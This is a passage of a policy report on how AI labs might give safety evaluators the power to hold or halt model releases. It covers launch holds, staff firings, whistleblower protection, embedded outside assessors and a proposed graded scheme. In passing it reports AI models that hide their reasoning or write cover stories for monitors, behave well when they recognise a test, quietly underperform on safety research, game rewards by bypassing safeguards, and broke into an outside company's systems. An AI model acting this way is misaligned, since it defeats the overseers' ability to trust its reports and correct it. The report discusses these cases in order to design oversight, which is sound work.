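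The holds are therefore worthwhile if the investigation finds the danger in more than about 13 per cent of those releases. If it finds the danger in half of them, the total loss per 100 releases falls from 7.2 delays to 5.3, and if it finds it in all of them, to 2.6. The 13 per cent threshold is much easier to meet than the standard for a veto, because the people who impose a hold need only a reasonable chance of learning something.

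A three-day hold after a single flag would not be worthwhile here. It would delay about 30 safe releases in every 100, doing as much harm as 3 full delays, and would prevent at most 0.8 delays' worth of harm. A hold that did a hundredth as much harm as a full delay would be worthwhile if the investigation found the danger in more than 38 per cent of cases. When specialists look for different dangers, a single flag is much stronger evidence, so a longer hold is easier to justify.

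A safety team's hold can still be useful if leadership can override it. Aghion and Tirole describe "contingent delegation", in which a subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior can reverse the action only by taking on some burden. If that burden outweighs the gain from reversing an ordinary decision but not the gain in a serious case, the superior steps in only in serious cases. Requiring the chief executive to explain an override to the board in writing could work this way. The chief executive would probably not do so to save three days on a routine launch, but would if the delayed model contained an urgent security fix.

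Reviewers might also flag releases more freely if a flag led only to a hold. If their false-alarm rate doubled to 10 per cent, 19 per cent of safe releases would draw flags from exactly two of the ten reviewers, up from 7.5 per cent, and 7 per cent would draw flags from three or more, up from 1.2 per cent. A lab that introduced holds would need to keep counting false alarms and adjust the threshold if they became more common.

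## What makes a safety team's power to halt fail inside a lab?

The calculations above assume that a reviewer who sees a danger will flag it. In a real lab, a flag would stop a launch planned by the reviewer's own bosses, who are under pressure from a rival's release date. The reviewer may also be wrong or be relying on an unreliable test.

### Dependence on leadership

Leadership hires the staff who would impose a hold, sets their pay, controls their resources and can dismiss them. In mid-2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a "superalignment" team, whose job was to prevent AI from disempowering or wiping out humanity. The newsletter Tech Brew, citing the *New Yorker*, reports that the team got only 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware. Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in May 2024, saying the company had prioritized "shiny products" over AI safety (Goldman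 and Kahn, 2024). A team that short of computing power may be unable to run 400 more attempts on a toxin filter, whatever its formal rights.

Many safety staff also own shares in their lab. Anthropic has now listed on Nasdaq, and OpenAI was preparing for its own listing in August. An evaluator at a listed company who stops a launch may see their savings fall the same day. A disaster would also lower the share price, but later, and it might never happen. There is no public evidence that a researcher has kept quiet for this reason, though anyone who had would be unlikely to say so.

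David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left in 2026 and explained why in an *Atlantic* essay on 3 October. He said that AI firms were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed from launch to launch with too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Robinson argued that OpenAI's method of releasing a model, looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response "guarantees periodic failures", which get bigger as the models get more capable, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

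In *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, Robinson told Simon (2026) that his main complaint was about culture. If he is right, giving evaluators written authority to hold a release might change little by itself, because staff in a hurry would treat holds as a nuisance and evaluators would learn not to impose them.

Other departures are harder to interpret. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, left Anthropic in February with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026), at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI around that time, for various reasons. In August Axios listed four more from OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, but gave no reasons. They may have left for a rest or a better offer, but each departure still lets leadership choose a successor.

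There is more direct evidence of a lab putting speed ahead of a warning. The *New York Times* reported that, months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) covers a letter of 29 October in which twenty House Democrats repeated this report to Altman. The employees were able to warn the executives, but if they had also been able to hold the tests until the monitoring worked, they might have prevented the break-in. OpenAI has since replayed the incident with new monitors, which flagged it more than 30 hours ahead, though it is easier to catch an attack that has already happened.

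### The firings at OpenAI

The lawmakers wrote mainly about three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI had fired in the week after its second pause. OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The company said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports.

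The researchers say they never gave confidential information to outsiders. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said OpenAI told him he was being fired because of how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded to their account with an internal memo as well as the public statement.

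OpenAI had reasons to worry about secrecy that were unrelated to silencing critics. It suspected a leak of model designs, and it fired the three researchers after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Leaked designs could also help a less careful developer, so protecting them is partly a safety measure.

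Neither side says that the three were trying to stop a launch, so the case doesn't show that OpenAI would punish someone for imposing a hold. It matters because of its effect on other staff. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and that if normal conduct could suddenly get someone fired, everyone was "left guessing where the line is". They have an interest in saying so, but staff can become afraid even if OpenAI was right to fire all three. An evaluator who doesn't know which outside conversations are allowed will have fewer of them, and may not call the toxicologist.

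### What protects someone who objects

The lawmakers asked Altman to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November and to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. That promise would have filled a gap in the law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote on X that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside their own company, but not those who go to the press or a private group. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes him and concludes that the three researchers probably wouldn't qualify for protection. Bullock thinks the law probably shouldn't cover disclosures to outside safety groups, though he withheld judgement on whether OpenAI had acted rightly.

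California's SB 53 protects some evaluators more specifically. A large developer may not punish employees responsible for assessing or managing the gravest risks if they report a danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or an appropriate person inside the company. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. Seven answers that no toxicologist has read may not amount to reasonable cause, so the evaluator has the weakest protection on the first evening, when a hold would be most useful.

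Anthropic promises that staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It also promises to investigate promptly, protect those who report from retaliation and update the board every quarter. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one director must be able to receive it. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of an employer, to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI directs staff who suspect a breach to its Raising Concerns Policy and promises to investigate their reports.

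All of this helps someone who thinks the company has broken a rule, but an evaluator who wants to delay a launch usually just disagrees with leadership about a risk. A manager who resents the delay can give the evaluator a mediocre review or leave them off the next launch, and it would be very hard to prove that either was retaliation.

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, has given up on reform from within and published an essay in October 2026 titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Resignations can put pressure on a lab, and the fear of losing researchers may have contributed to OpenAI's first pause. But researchers can threaten to leave only while they still work there. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and that they would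 also have complained most effectively. If every worried researcher took Bengio's advice, the remaining safety team might seldom use even an absolute veto. His advice makes more sense for people whose objections already change nothing, or who think their presence makes a reckless company look careful.

### Competition

Making it impossible to fire safety researchers would not remove the competitive pressure that led Jacob Coxon to leave Anthropic. Coxon worked on pre-training, so he helped build the models rather than test them for danger. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reported his resignation in September, and *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) set out his argument. He thought the labs' safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, though he did not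 call it fake. In his view, researchers who can see the dangers carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He also said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. His reply shows that at least some senior staff can say alarming things in public while still employed at a lab. He and Coxon seem to disagree less about the risk than about whether someone who believes in it should keep working at a lab.

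Anthropic makes the best-developed case for carrying on. It argues that a lab pausing alone could leave the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the lab that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

This argument can reverse the result of the earlier formula. If a rival's model would cause a fraction *s* of the harm anyway, waiting prevents only:

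(1 − *s*) × *p* × *H*

The evaluator with the toxin filter put *p* at 3 per cent and *H* at 200 times *D*, so waiting would prevent expected harm worth 6 × *D*. If a rival would cause 90 per cent of that harm regardless (*s* = 0.9), waiting prevents only 0.6 × *D*, and launching looks better. The decision then depends mostly on *s*, which the evaluator has no good way to estimate and the chief executive has reason to overestimate. Two labs could each set *s* at 0.9 because each expects the other to launch, and both would launch when both should have waited.

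The argument is much weaker against a short hold. A lab that waits three days to repair a filter loses three days to its rivals, which will seldom decide a race. And if the rivals' filters already block the same requests, *s* is close to zero.

Some of Anthropic's commitments depend on what its competitors do. The two strongest of these apply to "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

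| What Anthropic knows about competitors | What it undertakes to do |
| --- | --- |
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all those with such models can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay as needed to do so |
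| Strong evidence that one has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these requires a delay in the race that worries Coxon, where several labs are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic also concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, and its pause on general releases in November suggests it meant this. But because leadership has only promised to consider a pause, an evaluator can't hold it to one.

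On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman proposed that labs slow down together by agreeing on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raising each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

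Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that capable models get better at cheating for the rewards that reinforcement learning offers, sometimes by bypassing safeguards. A lab that used more reinforcement learning could therefore stay within the limit and still build a more dangerous model.

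A shared limit on ability, with a better measure, would strengthen a safety team because leadership could no longer argue that a rival will go ahead anyway. Someone would have to check that every lab was complying, and Anthropic's policy favours having outside bodies judge each developer's argument for safety. But the limit would not help with the toxin filter, since a filter can leak on a model well below the limit.

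### Tests that may not work

An evaluator usually needs a test result to justify a hold, and the tests are in doubt. METR examined part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October 2026. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, misalignment posed little risk of catastrophe. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do that much harm, and less because of the safeguards and training.

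METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made METR think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic deserves some credit for showing METR those examples. But the main reason for reassurance was the model's limited capability, and Anthropic intends each new model to be more capable than the last.

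Until recently, researchers could learn a lot from the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a cover story for whoever is monitoring them. At OpenAI, Korbak had been studying why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, and Balesni also studied the problem. When OpenAI fired them, it lost two of the people checking whether it could still trust its evidence.

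Labs increasingly use AI systems to do safety work, and OpenAI found in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. In its policy, Anthropic recommends very high standards of evidence once AI systems do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, because the systems may have manipulated what the assessors see.

A simple example shows what unreliable tests do to a safety team's authority. Suppose 5 in every 100 models are dangerous, and a test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of safe ones. The chance that a model which passes is dangerous is:

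(0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.6 per cent

Now suppose that half of the dangerous models the test would have caught recognise that they are being tested and behave well. The test then catches only 45 per cent of dangerous models, and the chance that a model which passes is dangerous rises to about 3 per cent. If the harm would be 100 times as bad as a delay, waiting is worthwhile whenever that chance is above 1 per cent. The lab should therefore launch after a pass in the first case and wait after a pass in the second, although the evaluator sees the same results in both.

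The power to stop a launch after a failed test is much less useful in the second case, because over half of the dangerous models pass. The evaluator would need the power to stop a launch even after a pass, on the grounds that passing is no longer strong enough evidence that a model is safe. The Columbia investigators wanted something close to this when they said managers should have to show that the shuttle was safe.

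But this power has no natural limit. Nobody can prove that a model isn't deceiving its testers, so a strict safety officer could refuse every launch with a respectable reason. METR's reasoning offers a partial solution, because evidence that a model couldn't do the harm even if it tried depends less on whether the model is well behaved. Still, a model that recognises a test might also hide what it can do. Leadership and the safety team would need to agree beforehand on how much evidence is enough, or they would argue about the standard at every launch.

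### When the safety team is wrong

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text-writing model, because it feared people would use it to produce spam and fake news. It published the model nine months later, after releasing smaller versions and seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Caution was reasonable because nobody had released such a model before, and the delay did little harm. But GPT-2 now looks weak, and each false alarm gives executives a reason to discount the next warning, even if the safety team raises no more false alarms than a sensible rule would.

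Safety staff can also focus too much on public release and overlook the risks of internal use. The models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased, so a veto over public release would not have stopped them. Mills reports that some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic now want the most advanced models to stay inside the companies. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". According to the company's policy, models with wide access inside a lab might interfere with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety. An evaluator who specialises in misuse by customers might block a release, believe the danger was over, and leave the model running on the company's systems.

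Sharing responsibility among more people would bring in more expertise, but it can also mean that nobody acts. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, had students listen over an intercom to what sounded like another student having a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85 per cent of those who thought they were the only listener reported it, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others were listening. Later experiments found a weaker effect when the danger was obvious, but a leak in 7 of 40 attempts is not an obvious danger.

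Anthropic relies on a large group in this way. It must commission an outside review if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits too much for outsiders to judge it. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust decides whether it does, and Anthropic notes that the many employees who see the full report can raise concerns. With at least 200 readers, each may assume that someone better qualified has already complained. OpenAI has a similar problem among its senior bodies. The three fired researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, and each could reasonably leave the reply to the other two.

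Staff also disagree about what they want to stop. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at OpenAI and Anthropic, and reports that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Some think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. Several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared they would choose profit over safety.

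Employees who tell a reporter about their fears are probably not typical of a company's staff, and nobody has published a count of how many hold each view. Both companies also say they are willing to slow down. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could delay releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed pre-training of a recent model to improve security. According to Korbak and colleagues, though, 394 OpenAI employees openly signed a petition on pacing AI development, so concern is not limited to a few anonymous sources.

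Members of a safety team may disagree about whether a model's risks can be fixed, and this affects what a hold can achieve. An evaluator who thinks the problem is fixable would use a three-day hold to repair the filter and then let the launch go ahead. A colleague who thinks nobody can control the next model would want to renew the hold every time it ran out. Leadership appoints whoever holds the power to halt a release, so it can choose the person less likely to use it.

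## How should labs divide the authority?

The main proposals differ over what should happen when safety staff object and the chief executive still wants to launch. Depending on the proposal, the chief executive could launch anyway, would need a second signature, would have to stop, or would have to persuade someone outside the company.

### Leadership decides, on advice

OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft let executives decide after hearing advice. The best argument for this is that someone has to weigh a leaky filter against the other safeguards, the contracts and the people who would benefit from the model, and only leadership sees all of these. This arrangement also makes clear who is responsible if the launch goes badly.

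In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) would keep this arrangement but improve the advice. The three lines come from a model that banks and other large companies use. Product and research teams are responsible for the risks they create. Risk and compliance staff help those teams and challenge them. Internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs, and report to the board instead of the chief executive.

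In a 2023 paper, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett argued that auditors could give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and hear from whistleblowers. He also acknowledged that auditing adds friction and that senior managers can capture the auditors. Auditors usually review how a company makes decisions, not individual decisions as they happen, so they wouldn't help an evaluator 36 hours before a launch. But they might notice if leadership had rejected every objection for a year.

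The European Code divides roles similarly, and METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, assigns those roles to specific jobs. For example, the head of research or product is responsible for the risks, and a chief risk officer monitors how the company handles them. METR says the draft isn't necessarily its ideal.

None of these roles prevents a chief executive from ignoring an accurate warning. Better advice helps when the executive lacks information, but it does little to address a conflict of interest.

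### A second signature, or a veto

Anthropic's policy requires the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to agree before a model is released. The chief executive remains responsible but can't launch a model by leaving an objection unanswered. The officer is senior enough to know about contracts and rivals, so colleagues can't easily dismiss the objection as naive. However, the officer can only sign or refuse, and refusing on thin evidence is a drastic step.

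METR's example places its strongest check, a form of co-approval, on internal deployment instead of public release. The check applies to one dangerous kind of model, which can either succeed half the time at machine-learning projects that take an expert at least eight hours, or more than double the speed of the lab's researchers. Before the lab uses such a model internally, a governance board and an outside organisation should both approve a safety case showing that the model will not sabotage the company or set off an unsafe acceleration in AI progress.

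Giving the safety team a veto would go further, taking the decision away from the people who gain most from a launch. No major lab's published framework includes a veto, and neither does METR's example. The nearest precedent is the third "key" that a task force proposed for NASA in 2002. The argument for a veto is that leaders bear little of the harm from a bad release, so their judgement of which risks are worth taking deserves less deference than their judgement of what customers want.

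A safety team bears little of the loss from a delay. It could find a respectable reason to refuse any launch, and leadership could respond only by replacing the team.

O'Brien and colleagues don't choose between these answers, but they say any division of authority should lead to restrictions when they are needed and not otherwise. They describe how Amazon lets customer-support staff pull a product from sale after reports of defects. They also cite the Covid-19 trials that AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly paused after participants fell ill. The company or its safety board could pause a trial, but before AstraZeneca could carry on with one of its own, regulators in five countries had to agree.

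O'Brien and colleagues call that process cumbersome, and a lab would not want to require five approvals to restart a model. Requiring more authority to restart a model than to stop it is still worth copying, because it lets a junior employee stop one without having to decide whether it should ever run again.

### Deciding from outside

In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue that private companies must not decide alone what is safe enough. Governments long ago stopped letting food and drug makers be the sole judges of whether their products are safe. Newman and colleagues object that Google alone decided how to define a danger threshold, whether its model had crossed it and how to respond. They want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds and oversee them.

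Outside standards are a more modest demand than outside approval of every launch, and they would probably help an evaluator more. An evaluator who could cite an outside standard for toxin filters would be in as strong a position as a NASA technical authority enforcing a written requirement.

Other proposals have outsiders check the company's work. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched an auditing institute called AVERI in January 2026. Its founding paper defines four levels of assurance, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

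Outsiders have less to gain from a launch, but they also know less about the model, and most of what they know comes from the company. Outside approval makes most sense for a few rare, irreversible steps, and very little sense for a problem found two days before a launch.

### Assessors inside the lab

Outsiders can learn more by working inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes arrangements that give independent evaluators similar access to a lab's systems, staff and documents as an employee has. Other industries already have inspectors on site. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two at every nuclear power plant. American meat plants may not slaughter animals unless a federal inspector is present, so the inspectors can stop production by leaving.

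The first trial in AI was in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents. The employee found several previously unknown weaknesses, and Anthropic fixed one, a bug that left some agents unmonitored, in less than 24 hours. Advice was enough in that case, but the repair was quick and nobody had to postpone a launch. METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They couldn't query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

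In September 2026 Altman promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that this looks a lot like contract work.

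Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff will examine whether OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on each request for more access. Transluce takes no payment and can publish which requests OpenAI refused. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and those may be the most worrying.

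Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who isn't on an approved list gets in touch, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That rule might well deter an evaluator worried about a toxin filter from calling. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

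Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that OpenAI also wants time to fix what assessors find before the assessors publish it. This delay is reasonable for a security flaw that others could exploit, but it also means that public pressure will usually come too late to affect the release decision.

The published terms do not let these assessors stop a launch. But Transluce can take concerns directly to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive its unredacted findings. This direct reporting may be the most useful part of the programme, because the committee can halt a release and will no longer have to rely on management to tell it about problems.

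Charnock and colleagues recommend that serious concerns go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or a similar body, and in exceptional cases to the government. They also warn that assessors who hope for more work from a lab may soften their findings. They suggest rotating assessors and requiring a cooling-off period before an assessor can join the lab.

### A graded scheme

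The scheme below is this report's own synthesis, not any lab's policy. It lets fairly junior people order brief stops, and requires more authority for longer stops and for steps that are harder to undo.

| Action | Who may take it | Limit | Reason for the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause a training run, a test or internal use | Anyone on duty in safety, security or research | 12 hours | Long enough to reach the safety lead overnight, and the work can resume from a saved copy |
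| Restrict a live model by blocking users, tightening a filter or restoring an older version | The person on call for incidents | 12 hours | Customers depend on the model, so someone senior should take over by morning |
| Hold a launch | Any evaluator assigned to it | 24 hours past the launch time | Long enough to repeat a test and have a specialist read the results |
| Extend the hold | The safety lead | 72 hours past the launch time in total | Long enough to repair and retest a safeguard, even if the launch was due on a Friday |
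| Extend it further | The chief executive or the board's safety committee | 14 days at a time | Someone has to make the case again before the launch slips indefinitely |
| Take a step that nobody can undo | The chief executive and the safety lead together, with the board's safety committee settling disagreements | No time limit | Without approval, the step doesn't happen |

No experiment shows that 24 hours works better than 18 or 36. A lab should treat these limits as a starting point and change them once it has its own records.

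The time limit on a launch hold starts at the scheduled launch time, no matter when the evaluator imposes the hold. Work on the problem starts immediately, and if the safety lead is satisfied before the scheduled time, the launch isn't delayed. Toyota's cord works in much the same way. Only evaluators assigned to the launch may impose a hold, which limits false alarms but still lets an evaluator act when they are the only specialist in a particular danger.

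A pause in training or internal use extends OpenAI's 30-minute rule to people who notice something the monitors missed. The safety lead decides when the work resumes, so a manager facing a deadline can't restart it. If the 12 hours pass without a decision, the work stays paused, so the lead can't end a pause by failing to respond. The person on call needs the safety lead's agreement to fully shut down a live model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a shutdown can break customers' own systems, which in some industries can cost lives, and suggest agreeing on backups with safety-critical customers beforehand.

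When a launch hold runs out, a hosted model launches unless someone extends the hold. Irreversible steps need explicit approval. These include publishing a model's weights and giving another company a copy, as happened before Microsoft's test in India. They also include giving a model above the lab's highest danger threshold access to the open internet or to the training of its successor. For publishing weights, an outside reviewer should also approve the safety case, as in METR's example. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) accepts part of this principle, arguing that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It acknowledges that these safety cases can't yet be as rigorous as those in aviation.

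The chief executive may override a launch hold only if a second person, who has no responsibility for the launch, also signs. Before signing, that person must read the raw results, not just a summary, and speak to the evaluator. Both sign a written explanation of why they think the evaluator is wrong or why the risk is worth taking.

The board's safety committee receives that explanation, and the evaluator's own account, at least six hours before the launch. That gives directors with other jobs time to read two short documents, talk to each other, and halt the release if the committee has that power. Notice may be shorter only if waiting would endanger people, for example because the new model contains an urgent security fix.

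The committee also appoints the safety lead, and only the committee may dismiss them, so leadership can't fill the post with someone who would never extend a hold.

### A specimen statement of intent

Under mission command, people use their discretion well only if they know its purpose. A board could issue a statement of that purpose with each hosted release.

> The company is releasing this model for research, programming and everyday work. It will run only on computers the company controls, so that staff can change or withdraw it. The model must not give anyone practical help to kill or injure people beyond what a textbook would give, break into other people's systems, or mislead the staff who test or monitor it. A launch date, a contract or a rival's release is never a reason to relax the board's limits on these risks. Without asking for approval, evaluators assigned to this release may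 hold it for up to 24 hours past the launch time, call any specialist on the standby list and run further tests. Staff on call may also act without approval to block users, tighten filters or restore the previous model for up to 12 hours. Staff must immediately tell the safety lead and the board's safety committee if a safeguard fails in a way that earlier tests did not reveal, if the model behaves differently when it seems to recognise a test, or if someone presses an evaluator to change or withhold a result. They should also report anything else they think a director would want to know before the launch.

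The comparison is with a textbook rather than with rivals' models, because otherwise every lab could excuse its leaks by citing another lab's. The board also has to attach numbers to the limits, such as the share of dangerous requests a filter must block. Any capable model carries some risk of these outcomes, so without numbers an evaluator could cite the statement to oppose every launch, and a chief executive could claim that every launch complied.

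### The 36-hour case

Suppose the evaluator finds the leak in the toxin filter at 9 p.m. on Tuesday, and leadership has already approved the launch for 9 a.m. on Thursday.

| Time | Advisory scheme | Co-approval | Graded scheme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tuesday, 9 p.m. | The evaluator sends an urgent report to the advisory group | The evaluator goes to the safety officer, who has already signed | The evaluator imposes a hold and calls a toxicologist on the standby list |
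| Wednesday | The group advises and the chief executive decides | The officer withdraws the signature, if the rules allow it, or lets it stand | The toxicologist reads the seven answers, while colleagues repeat the test on this model and an older one |
| Thursday, 9 a.m., with no clear answer | The model goes out unless the chief executive has stopped it | The model goes out, or stops with no date for a new decision | The launch waits up to 24 hours |
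| Friday, 9 a.m., with no clear answer | Customers have had the model for a day | Nothing changes until the officer or the chief executive gives way | The launch goes ahead unless the safety lead extends the hold to Sunday, 9 a.m. |

If the toxicologist reports on Wednesday afternoon that the answers only repeat a textbook, the model goes out on time under all three schemes, though the graded scheme uses a specialist's day and some computing time. If the toxicologist finds that two answers would help a poisoner and that the older model refuses the same requests, a sensible chief executive would delay the launch under any scheme. But the advisory scheme doesn't ensure that anyone calls a toxicologist, so the chief executive may never learn about the two answers.

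The schemes differ most when nobody knows by Thursday morning whether launching would cause harm. On the earlier figures, the chief executive and the evaluator both put the chance of harm at 3 per cent, but the chief executive considers the harm as bad as 10 full delays and the evaluator considers it as bad as 200. The chief executive therefore expects launching to do 0.3 of a delay's worth of harm, too little to justify the full delay.

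Suppose a one-day hold does only a thirtieth as much damage as the full delay. Leaving aside the time a repair would take, the chief executive should accept the hold if it has more than about an 11 per cent chance of preventing the harm. The evaluator should want it if the chance is above 0.6 per cent. A toxicologist is due to report on Thursday afternoon, so both conditions are probably met, and the two can agree to the hold without settling who is right about the harm.

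They may disagree again about the extension. A three-day delay would do a tenth as much damage as the full delay, so by the chief executive's figures the hold would need a 33 per cent chance of preventing the harm. If the toxicologist has cancelled and nobody can find another, the chief executive has a fair case for an override, and would have to make it in writing to the board's safety committee.

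The safety lead could also lift the hold in exchange for a change. The lab might launch on Thursday with detailed chemistry answers switched off, then restore them once engineers have repaired the filter. Most customers would hardly notice. Under co-approval the officer could bargain for the same change, but only by threatening to stop the launch altogether.

If the lab were publishing the weights, the hold would hardly matter, because the new finding would cancel the earlier approval. The lab could not publish the model until the chief executive and the safety lead had both signed again and the outside reviewer had approved a revised safety case.

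### Holds as weapons

Whoever imposes a hold should name the question it is meant to answer and the test that could answer it, so that it's harder for an evaluator to use every finding as an excuse for delay. A second hold for the same finding should require new evidence. All the evaluators' holds on one launch, including any extensions by the safety lead, should end within 72 hours of the scheduled launch time, so that five colleagues can't delay it for a week by taking turns.

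Because of that cap, someone who finds a real danger on the fourth day can only report it and hope that the chief executive or the board's committee acts. But without a cap, the hold would be a veto that staff could renew at will, and leadership would have good reason to abolish it.

Executives may object that the scheme blurs responsibility. After a disaster, a chief executive could point out that any of six evaluators could have held the launch and none did. Product teams might also check their own work less carefully because they expect the safety team to catch mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues make a related point about correcting deployed models, recommending that the whole process have one clear owner so that people can act decisively.

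The lab can reduce this problem by stating that a decision not to impose a hold isn't an approval. A named executive should still sign for each launch, and the head of research or product should still own its risks, as METR's example suggests. That won't fully protect the evaluators, because investigators would certainly ask why nobody imposed a hold. Some evaluators would therefore impose holds just to protect themselves. The lab has to accept a few of these, because punishing mistaken holds would soon discourage evaluators from imposing justified ones.

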